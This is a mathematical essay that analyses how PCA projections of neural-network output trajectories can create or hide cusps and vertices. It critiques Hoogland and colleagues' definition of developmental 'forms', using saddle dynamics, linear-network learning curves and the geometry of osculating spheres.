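Let δ be a small fraction, say 0.1, and consider views in which the visible speed drops below δ times the true speed at some point (own derivation). If θ is the angle between the direction of travel and the line of sight, the visible fraction of the speed is sin θ. So v has to lie within an angle of about δ of the line that the direction of travel traces on the unit sphere, or of that line's mirror image. The length L of this line is the total curvature, the total angle through which the curve turns. A strip reaching δ to each side of it has area 2δL, and the mirror image doubles this to 4δL. The whole sphere has area 4π, so the proportion of such views is about

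4δL / 4π = δL/π.

This estimate ignores overlaps between strips and the small caps at their ends. For a curve that turns through 180 degrees in total, L = π, and in about 10 per cent of views the visible speed falls below a tenth of the true speed somewhere along the curve. With three times as much turning, the estimate is 30 per cent.

Such a view can greatly exaggerate a bend. If the visible fraction of the speed at a point is δ, the plotted curvature there is κ|v·b|/δ³, where b is the unit vector perpendicular to the plane in which the curve is bending. Since |v·b| is at most δ, the plotted curvature can reach κ/δ² (own derivation). In the table's second row, the curve (t², t³, t) has a radius of curvature of 0.5 in space at t = 0, but a view that leaves a tenth of its speed visible reduces the plotted radius to 0.005.

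A random plane in thousands of dimensions hides most of the speed all the time, so there the useful comparison is with the typical visible speed (own derivation). Suppose u₁ and u₂ are random axes, scaled so that each component of the visible direction of travel behaves like a standard normal variable. This pair of numbers wanders around a plane, where its probability density at the origin is 1/(2π). While the direction of travel turns through a total angle L, the pair moves an average distance of L√(π/2). A disc of radius r around the origin is 2r wide, so the expected number of visits to it is about

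2r · L√(π/2) / (2π) = rL/√(2π).

The typical (root-mean-square) length of the pair is √2, so a drop to a fraction δ of that length corresponds to r = δ√2 and gives δL/√π. For L = π and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.18. The formula depends only on δ and L, so near-cusps are no rarer in high dimensions. In a real training run, L depends heavily on noise, because every random wobble between checkpoints adds to the total angle.

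### Folds and vertices appear in almost every view

A cusp requires a fairly special view, but a fold requires almost no special conditions. For the score along an axis u, the condition u·γ′ = 0 is one equation in one unknown, so a small change to the axis or the curve moves the solution slightly without removing it.

A trajectory γ projected onto a random axis u has L/π folds on average, where L is the total angle in radians through which its tangent γ′ turns (own derivation). A fold occurs wherever u·γ′ changes sign. If two tangent directions differ by an angle α, a random axis gives them opposite signs with probability α/π, in any number of dimensions. Adding these probabilities over the small turns along the curve gives L/π. A trajectory that turns through 180 degrees therefore has one fold per axis on average, whether or not it has any stages.

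The language model of Hoogland and colleagues has four stage boundaries in 50,000 training steps, and about 16 per cent of the run lies within 1,000 steps of a boundary. A single fold that was equally likely to fall at any step would therefore have a 16 per cent chance of landing that close to one. With three independent folds, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent (own derivation). These figures are rough, because real folds are neither independent nor spread evenly, but a score turning near a boundary is clearly weak evidence that the two are connected. Hoogland and colleagues also warn that a turning point at some critical time does not, on its own, show that an important developmental event happened then.

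Vertices are just as stable. At a vertex with κ″ ≠ 0, κ′ changes sign, so a slightly different curve also has a vertex nearby.

Folds and cusps in a projection need not mark special moments in the original motion, as a helix shows (own derivation). Rotating the helix (cos t, sin t, ct) while sliding it along its axis maps it onto itself, so when it is traced at constant speed, no moment differs from any other. From the side, it looks like the wave (sin t, ct), with a fold and a vertex at every peak and trough. Projected along its own tangent at t = 0, it becomes (cos t, sin t − t), a cycloid with a cusp at every full turn. A researcher who saw only the cycloid might divide this uniform motion into stages, with a boundary at every cusp.

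### Principal component planes are not random

All these results concern random or generic planes. PCA calculates its plane from the trajectory, so that plane could be one of the exceptions that "almost every" allows. The PCA plane could also be less likely than a random plane to show a cusp.

With (t², t³, t) it avoids the cusp. Suppose the checkpoints are spread evenly from t = −1 to t = 1 (own derivation). The variances of t², t³ and t are 4/45, 1/7 and 1/3. The only nonzero covariance is 1/5, between t³ and t. The PC scores, up to sign and centring, are then approximately

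- 0.85t + 0.53t³, with 81 per cent of the variance
- t², with 16 per cent
- 0.85t³ − 0.53t, with 3 per cent.

Plotting the first two scores gives a smooth arc with no cusp, because this curve spreads out most along t and the cusp is visible only when looking along that direction. Plotting the second and third scores gives a loop that closes at t ≈ ±0.79. The third score produces this loop, the most striking feature of the plot, although it accounts for only 3 per cent of the variance.

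The plane of the first two components therefore tends not to be perpendicular to a large, sustained movement. It can still be perpendicular to a brief or small one, and Hoogland and colleagues do find a cusp in this plane for their linear regression model. Fitting the axes to the curve can also create turning points that would not appear in random planes.

### Tilting the plane and measuring the full speed

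The difference between the two example curves suggests two tests for a sharp point at a checkpoint t₀. Both need only the output vectors already saved, so no further training is required.

The first test is to tilt the plane by replacing the axis u₂ with cos θ u₂ + sin θ w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to both axes, and to plot the trajectory again for several positive and negative values of θ. The test is then repeated with u₁ in place of u₂. A cusp that comes from a stop remains after almost every tilt, while one that comes from the view opens up, and for generic curves it must. *Projection genericity of space curves* (Wall, 2008) shows that moving the viewpoint of a generic curve produces every small deformation of the singularities in its projection, up to smooth changes of coordinates.

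At a cusp created by the projection, the trajectory is still moving in a hidden direction, and tilting the view towards w reveals only the part of that velocity along w. In 10,000 dimensions, a random w typically captures about a hundredth of it, so the cusp looks unchanged after a random tilt. It is better to tilt towards the hidden velocity itself, which can be estimated by subtracting the average output vector just before t₀ from the average just after, then removing the parts along u₁ and u₂. The tilts also shouldn't be too small. In the ε family, the curve still looks sharp after a tilt of 6 degrees to the positive side, although the same tilt to the other side shows a loop, so measuring the radius is safer than judging by eye.

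The second test leaves the plane alone and measures speed. With aᵢ as the output vector at checkpoint i and Δt as the number of steps between checkpoints, compare

full speed = |aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ| / Δt

with the visible speed, which is the same calculation using only the two plotted scores. The visible speed can never exceed the full speed. If the plot shows a large jump, the outputs really did change at least that much, while a pause in the plot guarantees nothing.

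When projection creates a cusp, the visible speed falls to zero but the full speed does not, so the ratio of visible to full speed also falls to zero. For the curve (t², t³, t) viewed along the third axis, this ratio is 0.78 at t = 0.5 and 0 at t = 0 (own derivation). At a real stop, both speeds fall to zero together. For (t², t³, t⁴) in the same view, the ratio approaches 1 at the stop because the curve arrives and leaves along a direction that lies in the plane of the plot.

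Noise affects the full speed much more than the speed in the plane (own derivation). If each of s outputs has independent noise of standard deviation σ in its change between checkpoints, then when nothing else is moving, the noise adds about σ√s to the length of the full difference and about σ√2 to its length in the plane. For s = 10,000, these are 100σ and 1.4σ, so noise can hide a real stop in the full speed. Averaging several neighbouring checkpoints before subtracting reduces the noise but blurs short pauses. A drop in the full speed also needs checking against the learning rate, since smaller training steps slow everything down whether or not the model has started to learn something new.

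A point can also stay sharp under the tilts while the speed in the full output space stays high. In that case the trajectory has a true corner, or a bend too tight for the checkpoints to resolve, where the outputs changed direction without pausing. The angle in the plot is a poor measure of the size of such a turn (own derivation). Suppose the velocity switches from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), a right angle. The turn looks like a reversal when viewed along (1, 1, 0), because the two projected velocities point in opposite directions, but the path looks straight when viewed along (1, −1, 0), because they coincide. Measuring the turn requires computing the angle between successive differences aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ in the full output space, again after averaging out the noise.

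## How a change in learning bends the trajectory

A trajectory turns when the outputs that were changing settle and different ones start to change. A stage boundary should therefore produce a turn, which should be sharper the more completely one change ends before the next begins. In the extreme case, training almost halts between the two changes, which happens when the run passes close to a saddle point.

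### Passing a saddle

A saddle is a point where the slope of the loss is zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. The simplest example is L = (x² − y²)/2, where x and y are two combinations of the network's parameters. Gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, moves straight downhill, so

x′ = −x and y′ = y.

Start at (1, ε), where ε is small and positive (own derivation). Then x = e^(−t) and y = εe^t, and their product stays at ε. The path is the hyperbola xy = ε, which comes in along the x axis and leaves along the y axis. Its speed is √(x² + y²), the distance from the saddle. The determinant x′y″ − y′x″ is −2xy = −2ε all along the path, so the curvature is

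κ = −2ε / (x² + y²)^(3/2).

The speed is lowest and the bend tightest at the vertex, x = y = √ε, where the speed and the radius of curvature both equal √(2ε). The passage from (1, ε) to (ε, 1) takes time ln(1/ε).

For ε = 0.01, the speed and radius at the vertex are both 0.14, and the passage takes about 4.6 time units. The path turns through 89 degrees. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the speed squared, so it falls 50 times more slowly at the vertex than at the start, which produces a plateau in the loss curve. A path that starts at (1, 0.5) bends around the saddle with a radius of 1, and its speed drops only from 1.12 to 1.

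The passage time grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the bend ten times tighter but only doubles the time, to 9.2. *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line* (2018) describes the same logarithmic dependence in systems with weak random noise, where ε is the size of the noise. Training is also noisy because each step uses a random batch of data, so even a run heading straight for a saddle would eventually drift off it.

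In parameter space, a saddle produces a corner, where the path arrives and leaves along perpendicular directions, rather than a cusp, where it would reverse. The trajectory consists of outputs, however, and near the saddle these depend roughly linearly on x and y. That linear map can distort the right angle, just as projection can.

### Skills learned one after another

Deep linear networks show where such saddles come from. They have several layers but no nonlinearity, so the whole network multiplies its input by a matrix. Their training dynamics are still nonlinear because the layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these dynamics for a network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.

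What such a network has to learn is the correlation matrix between inputs and desired outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern v with an output pattern u and has a strength s. If the initial weights line up with the modes, the network learns every mode independently. Its current strength m on a mode follows

τm′ = 2m(s − m),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Starting from a small m₀, the solution is the logistic curve

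m(t) = s / (1 + (s/m₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

which stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. It is halfway up at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/m₀ − 1), so strong modes rise first. In simulations, linear networks with small random initial weights followed these curves closely. A network with a tanh nonlinearity did too, though Saxe and colleagues caution that this probably depends on the task.

Each mode moves the output vector in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others (own derivation). For input xᵢ, the network outputs the sum over modes k of mₖ(t)(vₖ·xᵢ)uₖ. The output vector is therefore Σₖ mₖ(t)dₖ, where the fixed vector dₖ lists (vₖ·xᵢ)uₖ for all the inputs. The dot product of dₖ and dₗ contains the factor uₖ·uₗ, which is zero for different modes. If the modes rise one at a time, the trajectory follows one edge of a box and then the next.

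Consider two skills of equal size (own derivation):

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − 10))) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − 30))).

The point (p, q) goes from (0, 0) to near (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1). At t = 20, halfway between the two centres, p = 1 − q, and both skills change at the same rate r = p(1 − p). The second derivatives of p and q are −(2p − 1)r and (2p − 1)r. The speed is therefore √2 r, and the curvature formula gives a radius of √2 r/(2p − 1). The same formulas hold halfway between any two centres. If the gap between the centres is D, then q′/p′ goes from e^(−D) long before the turn to e^D long after it, which gives the total angle of the turn.

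| Centres | Speed halfway | Radius halfway | Total turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 50° |
| 10 and 15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 89° |
| 10 and 20 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 90° |
| 10 and 30 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 90° |

A single skill reaches a top speed of 0.25. When two skills have centres at 10 and 30, the trajectory slows to about a four-thousandth of that speed and turns a right-angled corner. As in the saddle passage, 1 − p and q behave near the corner like x and y with ε = e^(−20), and ln(1/ε) equals the gap of 20 between the centres. When the centres are at 10 and 11, the trajectory moves fastest in the middle of the turn, and the radius of curvature there is larger than the whole plot.

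The row for 10 and 15 is probably the most relevant to real training. The corner is already sharp, but the trajectory never comes close to stopping. If the loss is half the squared distance to (1, 1), its rate of decrease between the two rises never drops below about a third of its maximum. The loss curve would show only a slight slowdown there, while the plot of p against q would show a clear corner.

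Where a network falls in this table depends on its data and its initial weights (own derivation). With m₀ = 10⁻⁶ and time in units of τ, modes of strength 2 and 1 reach half their final strength at times 3.6 and 6.9. They take 1.1 and 2.2 to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, so their rises barely overlap. Modes of strength 1.1 and 1 reach the halfway point at 6.3 and 6.9, and the resulting turn is much like the one in the table for centres at 10 and 11. Separating these two modes as clearly as centres at 10 and 15 would require an m₀ of around 10⁻²⁴.

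### How far the saddle picture extends

In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) found the same logistic curves in a one-layer linear-attention transformer trained on in-context regression. They assume that the regression tasks and the inputs share principal directions, which lets the modes separate. The time to learn a direction is proportional to 1/s², where s is now the variance of the inputs along it, so a direction with twice the variance takes a quarter of the time.

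The regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues solves a similar task, but its inputs have the same variance in every direction, so it would learn all the directions at once under this formula. Its separate stages must have another cause, perhaps in the parts of a transformer that the linear model leaves out.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a more general mechanism. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one, for example by setting the weights of its extra units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) to zero. They prove that any point where the narrow network's training would stop is also a stopping point for the wide network, usually a saddle. They also prove that the wide network can follow paths from one such saddle to the next, gaining one effective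 unit each time. Their argument that training stays near these paths is partly heuristic, and they note that the same architectures can train smoothly from other initial weights.

They also find that what sets the timing of the stages depends on the architecture. The data's singular values separate the stages in linear networks, while differences between the heads' initial weights separate them in linear self-attention. A corner in the trajectory of a linear self-attention model might therefore mark the moment when one head happened to start learning, and a run with different initial weights could turn at another time.

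The theory is incomplete for deeper nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the escape from the first saddle and cites experiments that show several plateaus. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training in deeper networks.

Even where the theory is complete, it doesn't always predict separate corners. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) studies networks with small random initial weights, whose squared size is proportional to ρ. With a fixed number of modes, the network stays near each saddle for a time of order ln(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that doesn't grow as ρ shrinks. But when the number of modes grows with the size of the network, their strengths become closely spaced and the steps merge into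 a continuous front. By time t, the front has passed every mode stronger than ln(1/ρ)/(2t). The trajectory then turns continuously and no moment marks a boundary, though its PCA scores can still have turning points.

### A heuristic that runs out

The language model's test loss has no plateaus, so a saddle of the whole loss is a poor explanation for the bends in its trajectory. In Appendix B.4, Hoogland and colleagues propose a toy model in which only part of the learning stops.

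Let f be the model's outputs on the fixed inputs and f* the correct outputs, with squared error as the loss. On some subset J of the inputs there is a heuristic h, a set of outputs that is not optimal but is easy to reach. For example, J could be passages that repeat earlier text, and h the predictions of a bigram table. On J, the error f − f* is the sum of f − h and h − f*, so the gradient of the loss splits into

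∇E + ∇S + R.

Here E is the squared distance between f and h on J, S is the squared error on all the other inputs, and R = 2⟨h − f*, ∇f⟩, with the product taken over J.

The model first assumes that |⟨h − f, ∇f⟩| is much larger than |⟨h − f*, ∇f⟩| on J. This means that changing the parameters can easily move the outputs towards the heuristic but can hardly correct the heuristic's mistakes, so R is negligible. The model also assumes that E falls quickly and S slowly, and that E reaches a local minimum at a time t₀ while S is still falling. At t₀ the heuristic is exhausted, but the total loss keeps falling.

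This does bend the trajectory without stopping it. For example, one output might approach the heuristic as x = 1 − e^(−t) while another drifts as y = 0.05t (own derivation). The determinant is 0.05e^(−t). Dividing it by the cube of the speed gives the curvature, which peaks where e^(−t) = 0.05/√2, at t ≈ 3.3. The radius there is 0.13, about the same as in the saddle passage with ε = 0.01. But the speed never falls below 0.05, and the trajectory doesn't speed up again.

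In this example E = e^(−2t), which falls forever and has no minimum. For E to reach a minimum at a finite t₀, something has to pull the outputs on J away from the heuristic again, and this conflicts with the other assumptions (own derivation). Under gradient flow,

E′ = −∇E·(∇E + ∇S + R).

If E′ is zero because ∇E is zero, the first assumption fails at t₀, since its larger side, |∇E|/2, is then zero. If ∇E is not zero, the supposedly slow part, ∇S + R, must oppose it and be at least as large. So the assumptions describe the approach to the heuristic better than they describe t₀ itself.

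The last assumption is the hardest to justify. An ordinary minimum is quadratic, so E rises like (t − t₀)² on either side. Hoogland and colleagues need a quartic minimum, where the second and third derivatives also vanish, because their definition of a form requires contact of order 4 between the trajectory and a sphere centred on h. They give no reason why training would produce one, and almost any small change to E(t) would make it quadratic.

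The saddle passage shows what happens without this assumption (own derivation). Take the saddle itself as the heuristic. The squared distance to it is

x² + y² = 2ε cosh(2(t − t₀)) ≈ 2ε + 4ε(t − t₀)²,

an ordinary quadratic minimum. The path still has a vertex, but at ε = 0.01 the vertex is at (0.1, 0.1) and the centre of its osculating circle is at (0.2, 0.2), on the opposite side of the path from the saddle. So a real corner at a heuristic doesn't put the heuristic at the centre of the circle, although the two get closer as ε shrinks.

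A graph of the squared distance wouldn't show the difference. At ε = 0.01 the path moves so slowly that the distance stays below a tenth of its starting value for half of the passage, and the curve looks flat at the bottom. Slow movement past a quadratic minimum therefore looks much like the flat bottoms that Hoogland and colleagues treat as evidence for forms in their graphs of this kind.

The toy model differs from the experiments in two further ways. It uses squared error, while the language model trains on cross-entropy, for which the gradient does not split in this way. It also predicts contact only for the outputs on J, whereas the plots combine outputs on all the inputs, including outputs that are still changing at t₀. These differences don't undermine the simpler idea that a trajectory bends when a fast change ends and a slow one continues, which doesn't require a quartic minimum.

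### Stage changes that leave no bend

A trajectory can also cross a real stage boundary in a straight line. Suppose two mechanisms form at times 10 and 30 and both raise the same logits by the same amounts. The trajectory moves along a line, almost stops at t = 20 and then continues in the same direction, so only the crowding of the dots shows the pause. Modes of a linear network can't do this, because their directions are perpendicular, but a transformer could, for example if a second attention head strengthens predictions that an earlier head already makes.

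The network may also reorganise before its outputs change. Martin and colleagues analyse an early phase of this kind, called silent alignment. During this phase, the network's future learning directions turn towards those of the data, while the loss stays at its initial value and the outputs remain of order ρ. In a run with ρ = 10⁻⁸, the phase would look like a single dot at the start of the trajectory. Applying PCA to the weights instead wouldn't help much, because they are still tiny too. The language model's induction heads may be a similar case, since they began to work together before its outputs changed.

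Finally, a skill may affect too few of the fixed inputs to produce a visible bend. Suppose a common skill shifts all 10,000 logits in the output vector by 1, and a rare skill shifts only 50 of them by 1 (own derivation). The common skill moves the trajectory by √10,000 = 100 and the rare one by √50 ≈ 7. If the rare skill starts while the common one is still developing at the same rate per logit, the direction of travel changes by only 4 degrees. If it starts afterwards, the corner is a right angle in the full output space but is hard to see in the plot. A step in the middle of training adds a quarter of its squared length to the variance, which is 2,500 for the common skill and 12.5 for the rare one. The rare skill therefore adds only 0.5 per cent as much variance as the common one, while even the third component of the language model explains 7 per cent of the variance.

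Rare skills also tend to come late. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes a model by Nam and colleagues that learns many parity tasks (deciding whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even). Some tasks appear far more often in training than others, and the model learns the most frequent first, each along a sigmoid curve. If the fixed inputs are a random sample of the same data, the skills learned last also change the fewest outputs, so the plot is most likely to miss the latest boundaries.

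## Requiring a feature in every projection

A sharp point in one plot can be an artifact of the viewing direction, so Hoogland and colleagues require a cusp or vertex to appear in all three plots. If the centres of the circles are also consistent with each other, they call the result a form and regard the agreement as evidence that the features are real.

They state the requirement both as a working rule and as a formal definition. Almost every moment of a typical trajectory satisfies the definition, but the rule, applied exactly, allows only moments when the trajectory stops.

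### How to find a form

Write γ = (γ₁, γ₂, γ₃) for the smoothed trajectory in the space V of the first three components. The search has four steps.

1. Plot each pair of scores and draw the osculating circles and the evolute in all three plots.
2. Look for a time t₀ at which every plot has a vertex or a cusp.
3. Note the centre in each plot. At a vertex this is the centre of the osculating circle. At a cusp it is the sharp point itself, treated as a circle of radius zero.
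4. Check that the centres lift, meaning that a single point Q = (q₁, q₂, q₃) projects to all three of them.

Each coordinate of Q appears in two of the plots, so the last step requires three pairs of numbers to agree. If they do, (t₀, Q) is a form. In the regression transformer, for example, the boundary between the second and third stages has a cusp in the first plot and vertices in the other two. Hoogland and colleagues place a form there at (343, −65, 45).

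Q is a point in output space, so it represents a complete set of outputs on the fixed inputs, even if no checkpoint produces them. Hoogland and colleagues picture the trajectory as circling Q for a while. They then inspect Q's most extreme outputs to work out what kind of function it represents.

### From three planes to a sphere

Lemma B.4 connects the three plots with the trajectory in V. Put hₖ = γₖ − qₖ, the difference between the trajectory and Q in score k. In the plane of scores i and j, the squared distance from the trajectory to the centre is hᵢ² + hⱼ². A vertex or cusp there means contact of order at least 4, so the first three derivatives of this sum vanish at t₀. The lemma concludes that the trajectory in V has order-4 contact with a sphere around Q. The proof adds up the three planes:

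(h₁² + h₂²) + (h₁² + h₃²) + (h₂² + h₃²) = 2(h₁² + h₂² + h₃²).

If the first three derivatives of every bracket on the left vanish, so do those of the squared distance from γ to Q.

The form potential is the squared distance from the model's outputs to Q, which one can compute at every checkpoint without smoothing. If (t₀, Q) is a form, the potential should be flat around t₀. Hoogland and colleagues plot it for both language forms and for three of the four regression forms. They treat the flat bottoms as evidence for forms "by definition", independent of the plane plots.

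Definition B.5 uses the lemma's conclusion to define a form as any pair (t₀, Q) for which the trajectory in V has order-4 contact with a sphere around Q. But the lemma holds in only one direction, because the derivatives of the sum of the three brackets can vanish even when those of the separate brackets do not.

The curve (t², t³, t) with Q = (1/2, 0, 0) shows this at t = 0 (own derivation). The squared distances in the three planes are

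- first and second: 1/4 − t² + t⁴ + t⁶
- first and third: 1/4 + t⁴
- second and third: t² + t⁶.

Only the middle one has order-4 contact. Their sum is 1/2 + 2t⁴ + 2t⁶, because the −t² and t² terms cancel. So the curve has a form at t = 0 by the definition, although two of the three plots fail the rule.

### Almost every moment satisfies the definition

In fact this curve has a form at every t. To see why, take any smooth curve γ in three dimensions and let F(t) = |γ(t) − Q|² (own derivation). Setting its first three derivatives to zero gives

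(γ − Q)·γ′ = 0

(γ − Q)·γ″ = −|γ′|²

(γ − Q)·γ‴ = −3γ′·γ″.

These three linear equations for the coordinates of Q have exactly one solution whenever γ′, γ″ and γ‴ are linearly independent, meaning that they don't all lie in one plane. Every such moment therefore has its own Q and counts as a form.

The sphere around this Q is a classical object called the osculating sphere. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Osculating sphere* describes it as the limit of a sphere through four points of the curve as the points move together. MathWorld's *Osculating Sphere* gives its centre as

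γ + ρN + (ρ′/τ)B,

where ρ is the radius of curvature, ρ′ is its rate of change per unit of distance and τ is the torsion. The unit vector N points towards the inside of the bend, and B is perpendicular to the plane in which the curve is bending. The formula breaks down where τ = 0, which for a generic curve happens only at isolated moments.

In Uribe-Vargas's *On Vertices, Focal Curvatures and Differential Geometry of Space Curves*, a curve in n dimensions has contact of order at least n + 1 with its osculating sphere at an ordinary point and at least n + 2 at a vertex. A vertex therefore requires contact of order at least 4 in the plane and at least 5 in three dimensions. Definition B.5 adds a third dimension but still uses 4, which ordinary points in space already reach.

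With order 5, the definition would single out isolated moments or none. The curve (t², t³, t) has no such moments, because the fourth derivative of F is 24 + 360t², which is never zero (own derivation). The helix from the discussion of projection has none either. Uribe-Vargas gives the condition for a vertex in space as (ρ′/τ)′ + ρτ = 0. On a helix, ρ and τ are constant and nonzero, so the condition reduces to ρτ = 0, which cannot hold. Under Definition B.5, however, every moment of this uniform motion is a form.

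However, raising the order to 5 means the test needs four derivatives of a noisy curve, and each differentiation magnifies the noise. The required order also depends on how many components the researcher keeps. With four components it would be 6, so a moment could stop qualifying because the researcher included one more component. This is awkward because the moment is supposed to be an object in function space, which does not depend on that choice.

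Looking for moments when the sphere's radius stops changing is an unreliable shortcut. Uribe-Vargas shows that the radius is also stationary at "pseudo-vertices", where the centre of the sphere lies in the plane in which the curve is bending. On the helix, the radius never changes.

### The working rule allows only stops

The working rule asks for much more than the definition. If the first three derivatives of all three planar sums vanish, we can recover each score separately:

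h₁² = ½[(h₁² + h₂²) + (h₁² + h₃²) − (h₂² + h₃²)],

and likewise for h₂² and h₃². The first three derivatives of every hₖ² must therefore vanish at t₀. Written out, this gives

hₖγₖ′ = 0

γₖ′² + hₖγₖ″ = 0

3γₖ′γₖ″ + hₖγₖ‴ = 0.

Hoogland and colleagues derive the same three equations and use the first as a check on their forms, but they don't combine it with the second. Together, the two equations imply that the whole three-component trajectory stops at t₀ (own derivation). By the first equation, either γₖ′ or hₖ is zero. If hₖ is zero, the second equation becomes γₖ′² = 0, so γₖ′ = 0 in both cases, and this holds for every k.

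However, Hoogland and colleagues see no such stops in the trajectory itself, and they propose forms as a replacement for critical points of the loss. If applied exactly, their rule would detect only the kind of stop that forms were meant to make unnecessary.

The argument does not use the third equation. The first two require only contact of order 3 in each plane, which every osculating circle has, at a vertex or anywhere else. So while all three plotted curves are moving, the centres of their osculating circles are never consistent with one another, whether or not the circles are at vertices.

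The second equation also determines where Q lies, because it reduces to hₖγₖ″ = 0 when γₖ′ = 0. An ordinary stop has nonzero acceleration in every score, so every hₖ is zero and Q is the point where the trajectory stopped. Q can lie elsewhere only if the first three derivatives of at least one score are all zero, which means that score hardly changes for a while.

The rule thus excludes the motion that forms are supposed to describe. Suppose the trajectory follows the circle (cos t, sin t, 0), with Q at the origin (own derivation). Its distance from Q is constant, so the contact is about as good as possible. But in the plane of the first and third scores, the circle projects to a line segment, and the squared distance from Q is cos² t, which is not flat to third order at any t. Tilting the circle doesn't help, because the rule requires each coordinate to stop separately, and a point moving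 round a circle never stops.

### Approximate forms

The natural reply is that nobody expects an exact form in a real training run, where the trajectory is a smoothed curve through noisy points. Even if no curve satisfies the rule exactly, curves that nearly satisfy it may still be interesting.

In a near miss, two scores usually turn at the same time while the third keeps moving. Suppose that at t₀ the first two scores turn with accelerations a₁ and a₂, and the third moves at speed v (own derivation). The plot of the first two scores has a cusp, which puts Q at (γ₁, γ₂). The plot of the first and third looks locally like a parabola, and its osculating circle has radius v²/|a₁|, with its centre displaced by that distance along the first axis. The values of q₁ from these two plots therefore differ by v²/|a₁|. Similarly, the values of q₂ from the plot of the first two scores and the plot of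 the second and third differ by v²/|a₂|. Only q₃ is the same in both of its plots.

So the centres agree to within a tolerance δ when v² is less than δ times each acceleration. This can happen because the trajectory nearly stops or because it goes round a very tight bend at normal speed. Either might be worth knowing about. The rule therefore detects a sharp bend rather than an orbit, and the best estimate of Q is a point close to the bend.

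For example, plotting the first two coordinates of the curve (t², t² + t³, wt) gives a cusp at t = 0 for any w (own derivation).

| Speed w of the third score | Centre, first and second scores | Centre, first and third | Centre, second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.41, 0.01) |
| 0.1 | (0, 0) | (0.005, 0) | (0.005, 0) |

At w = 1, the plots differ by half a unit in q₁, which anyone would notice. At w = 0.1, they differ by at most 0.005, and the vertices in the second and third plots lie at t = 0 and t ≈ 0.0025. A researcher would surely accept this as a form. The speed is 0.1 at t = 0, compared with about 5.4 at t = 1, so this form is a near-stop.

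The example also shows that the three plots are not independent evidence, because each score appears in two of them. When two scores turn together while the third is moving slowly, the plot of those two has a cusp, and the other two plots automatically have tight bends with vertices close by. The only coincidence to explain is therefore that two scores turn together. A random projection of a gently curving path would give each score one turning point anyway.

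Agreement across planes doesn't rule out a smoothing artifact either. If smoothing shifts or blunts a turn in the first score, both plots that contain that score show the change at the same moment.

### The coordinate checks

Hoogland and colleagues test their forms numerically using the first equation, hₖγₖ′ = 0, which requires each score either to have a turning point at t₀ or to equal the corresponding coordinate of Q. They set aside the scores with a turning point nearby, since these already satisfy the equation, and compare each remaining score with its coordinate of Q. The first regression form has no published coordinates, which leaves five forms and 15 scores. Nine of the scores have a turning point nearby, and the other six compare as follows.

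| Form | Score | Trajectory at t₀ | Coordinate of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, second form | third | 45 | 45 |
| Regression, third form | first | 64 | 61 |
| Regression, fourth form | second | 68 | 63 |
| Language, first form | first | 109 | 99 |
| Language, second form | first | −31 | −21 |
| Language, second form | second | 33 | 33 |

The agreement is good. For comparison, the two language forms, at (99, −5, 14) and (−21, 33, 30), are about 127 apart.

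But most of this agreement follows from the geometry of osculating circles alone (own derivation). The centre of an osculating circle lies on the line perpendicular to the direction of motion. In four of the five forms, two scores are turning and only one is moving. In a plot of the moving score against either of the others, the curve runs parallel to the moving score's axis, so the centre must have the same value of that score as the trajectory. The match holds at any moment when the other score turns, with or without a vertex, and even if the three centres don't fit together. The small differences probably arise because the other scores turn near t₀ rather than exactly at it.

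The second language form differs because two of its scores are moving. In the plane of those two scores, the trajectory is at (−31, 33) and Q is at (−21, 33), directly to its right. If Q is the centre of the osculating circle, the trajectory must be moving vertically in this plane, so the first score must be momentarily stationary, to within rounding. That conflicts with counting it among the scores that have no turning point nearby.

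Checking the second equation, γₖ′² + hₖγₖ″ = 0, would be a real test, but the paper does not report this check. For the six scores in the table, hₖ is zero or small. Where hₖ is zero, the equation requires γₖ′ = 0, but these scores are in the table because they have no turning point nearby. Where hₖ is small but not zero, the equation can hold only if the acceleration γₖ″ is large.

For the nine scores set aside, γₖ′ is close to zero, so the equation requires hₖγₖ″ to be close to zero too. At an ordinary turning point γₖ″ is not zero, so Q must also match the trajectory in these scores. For the second regression form, checking this would mean comparing 343 and −65 with the first and second scores at t₀. If the two scores turn exactly together, the differences are the radii v²/|a₁| and v²/|a₂|, which also determine whether the centres lift.

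Hoogland and colleagues also argue that the forms "tightly constrain" the score curves by determining where they turn and some of their values. The derivation suggests that the dependence is mostly the reverse, because someone who knows when the scores turn can predict the values in the table without knowing anything about forms.

### How much disagreement to allow

A tolerance makes the rule usable, but it must be small compared with the radii of the trajectory's ordinary bends. The disagreement between two centres is roughly the radius of a bend, so a tolerance of 10 accepts any bend of radius up to about 10 in the relevant plots, provided that two scores turn together. This tolerance picks out a few unusual corners if most of the trajectory's turns have radii of 50 or more, but it accepts half of the turns if half have radii below 10.

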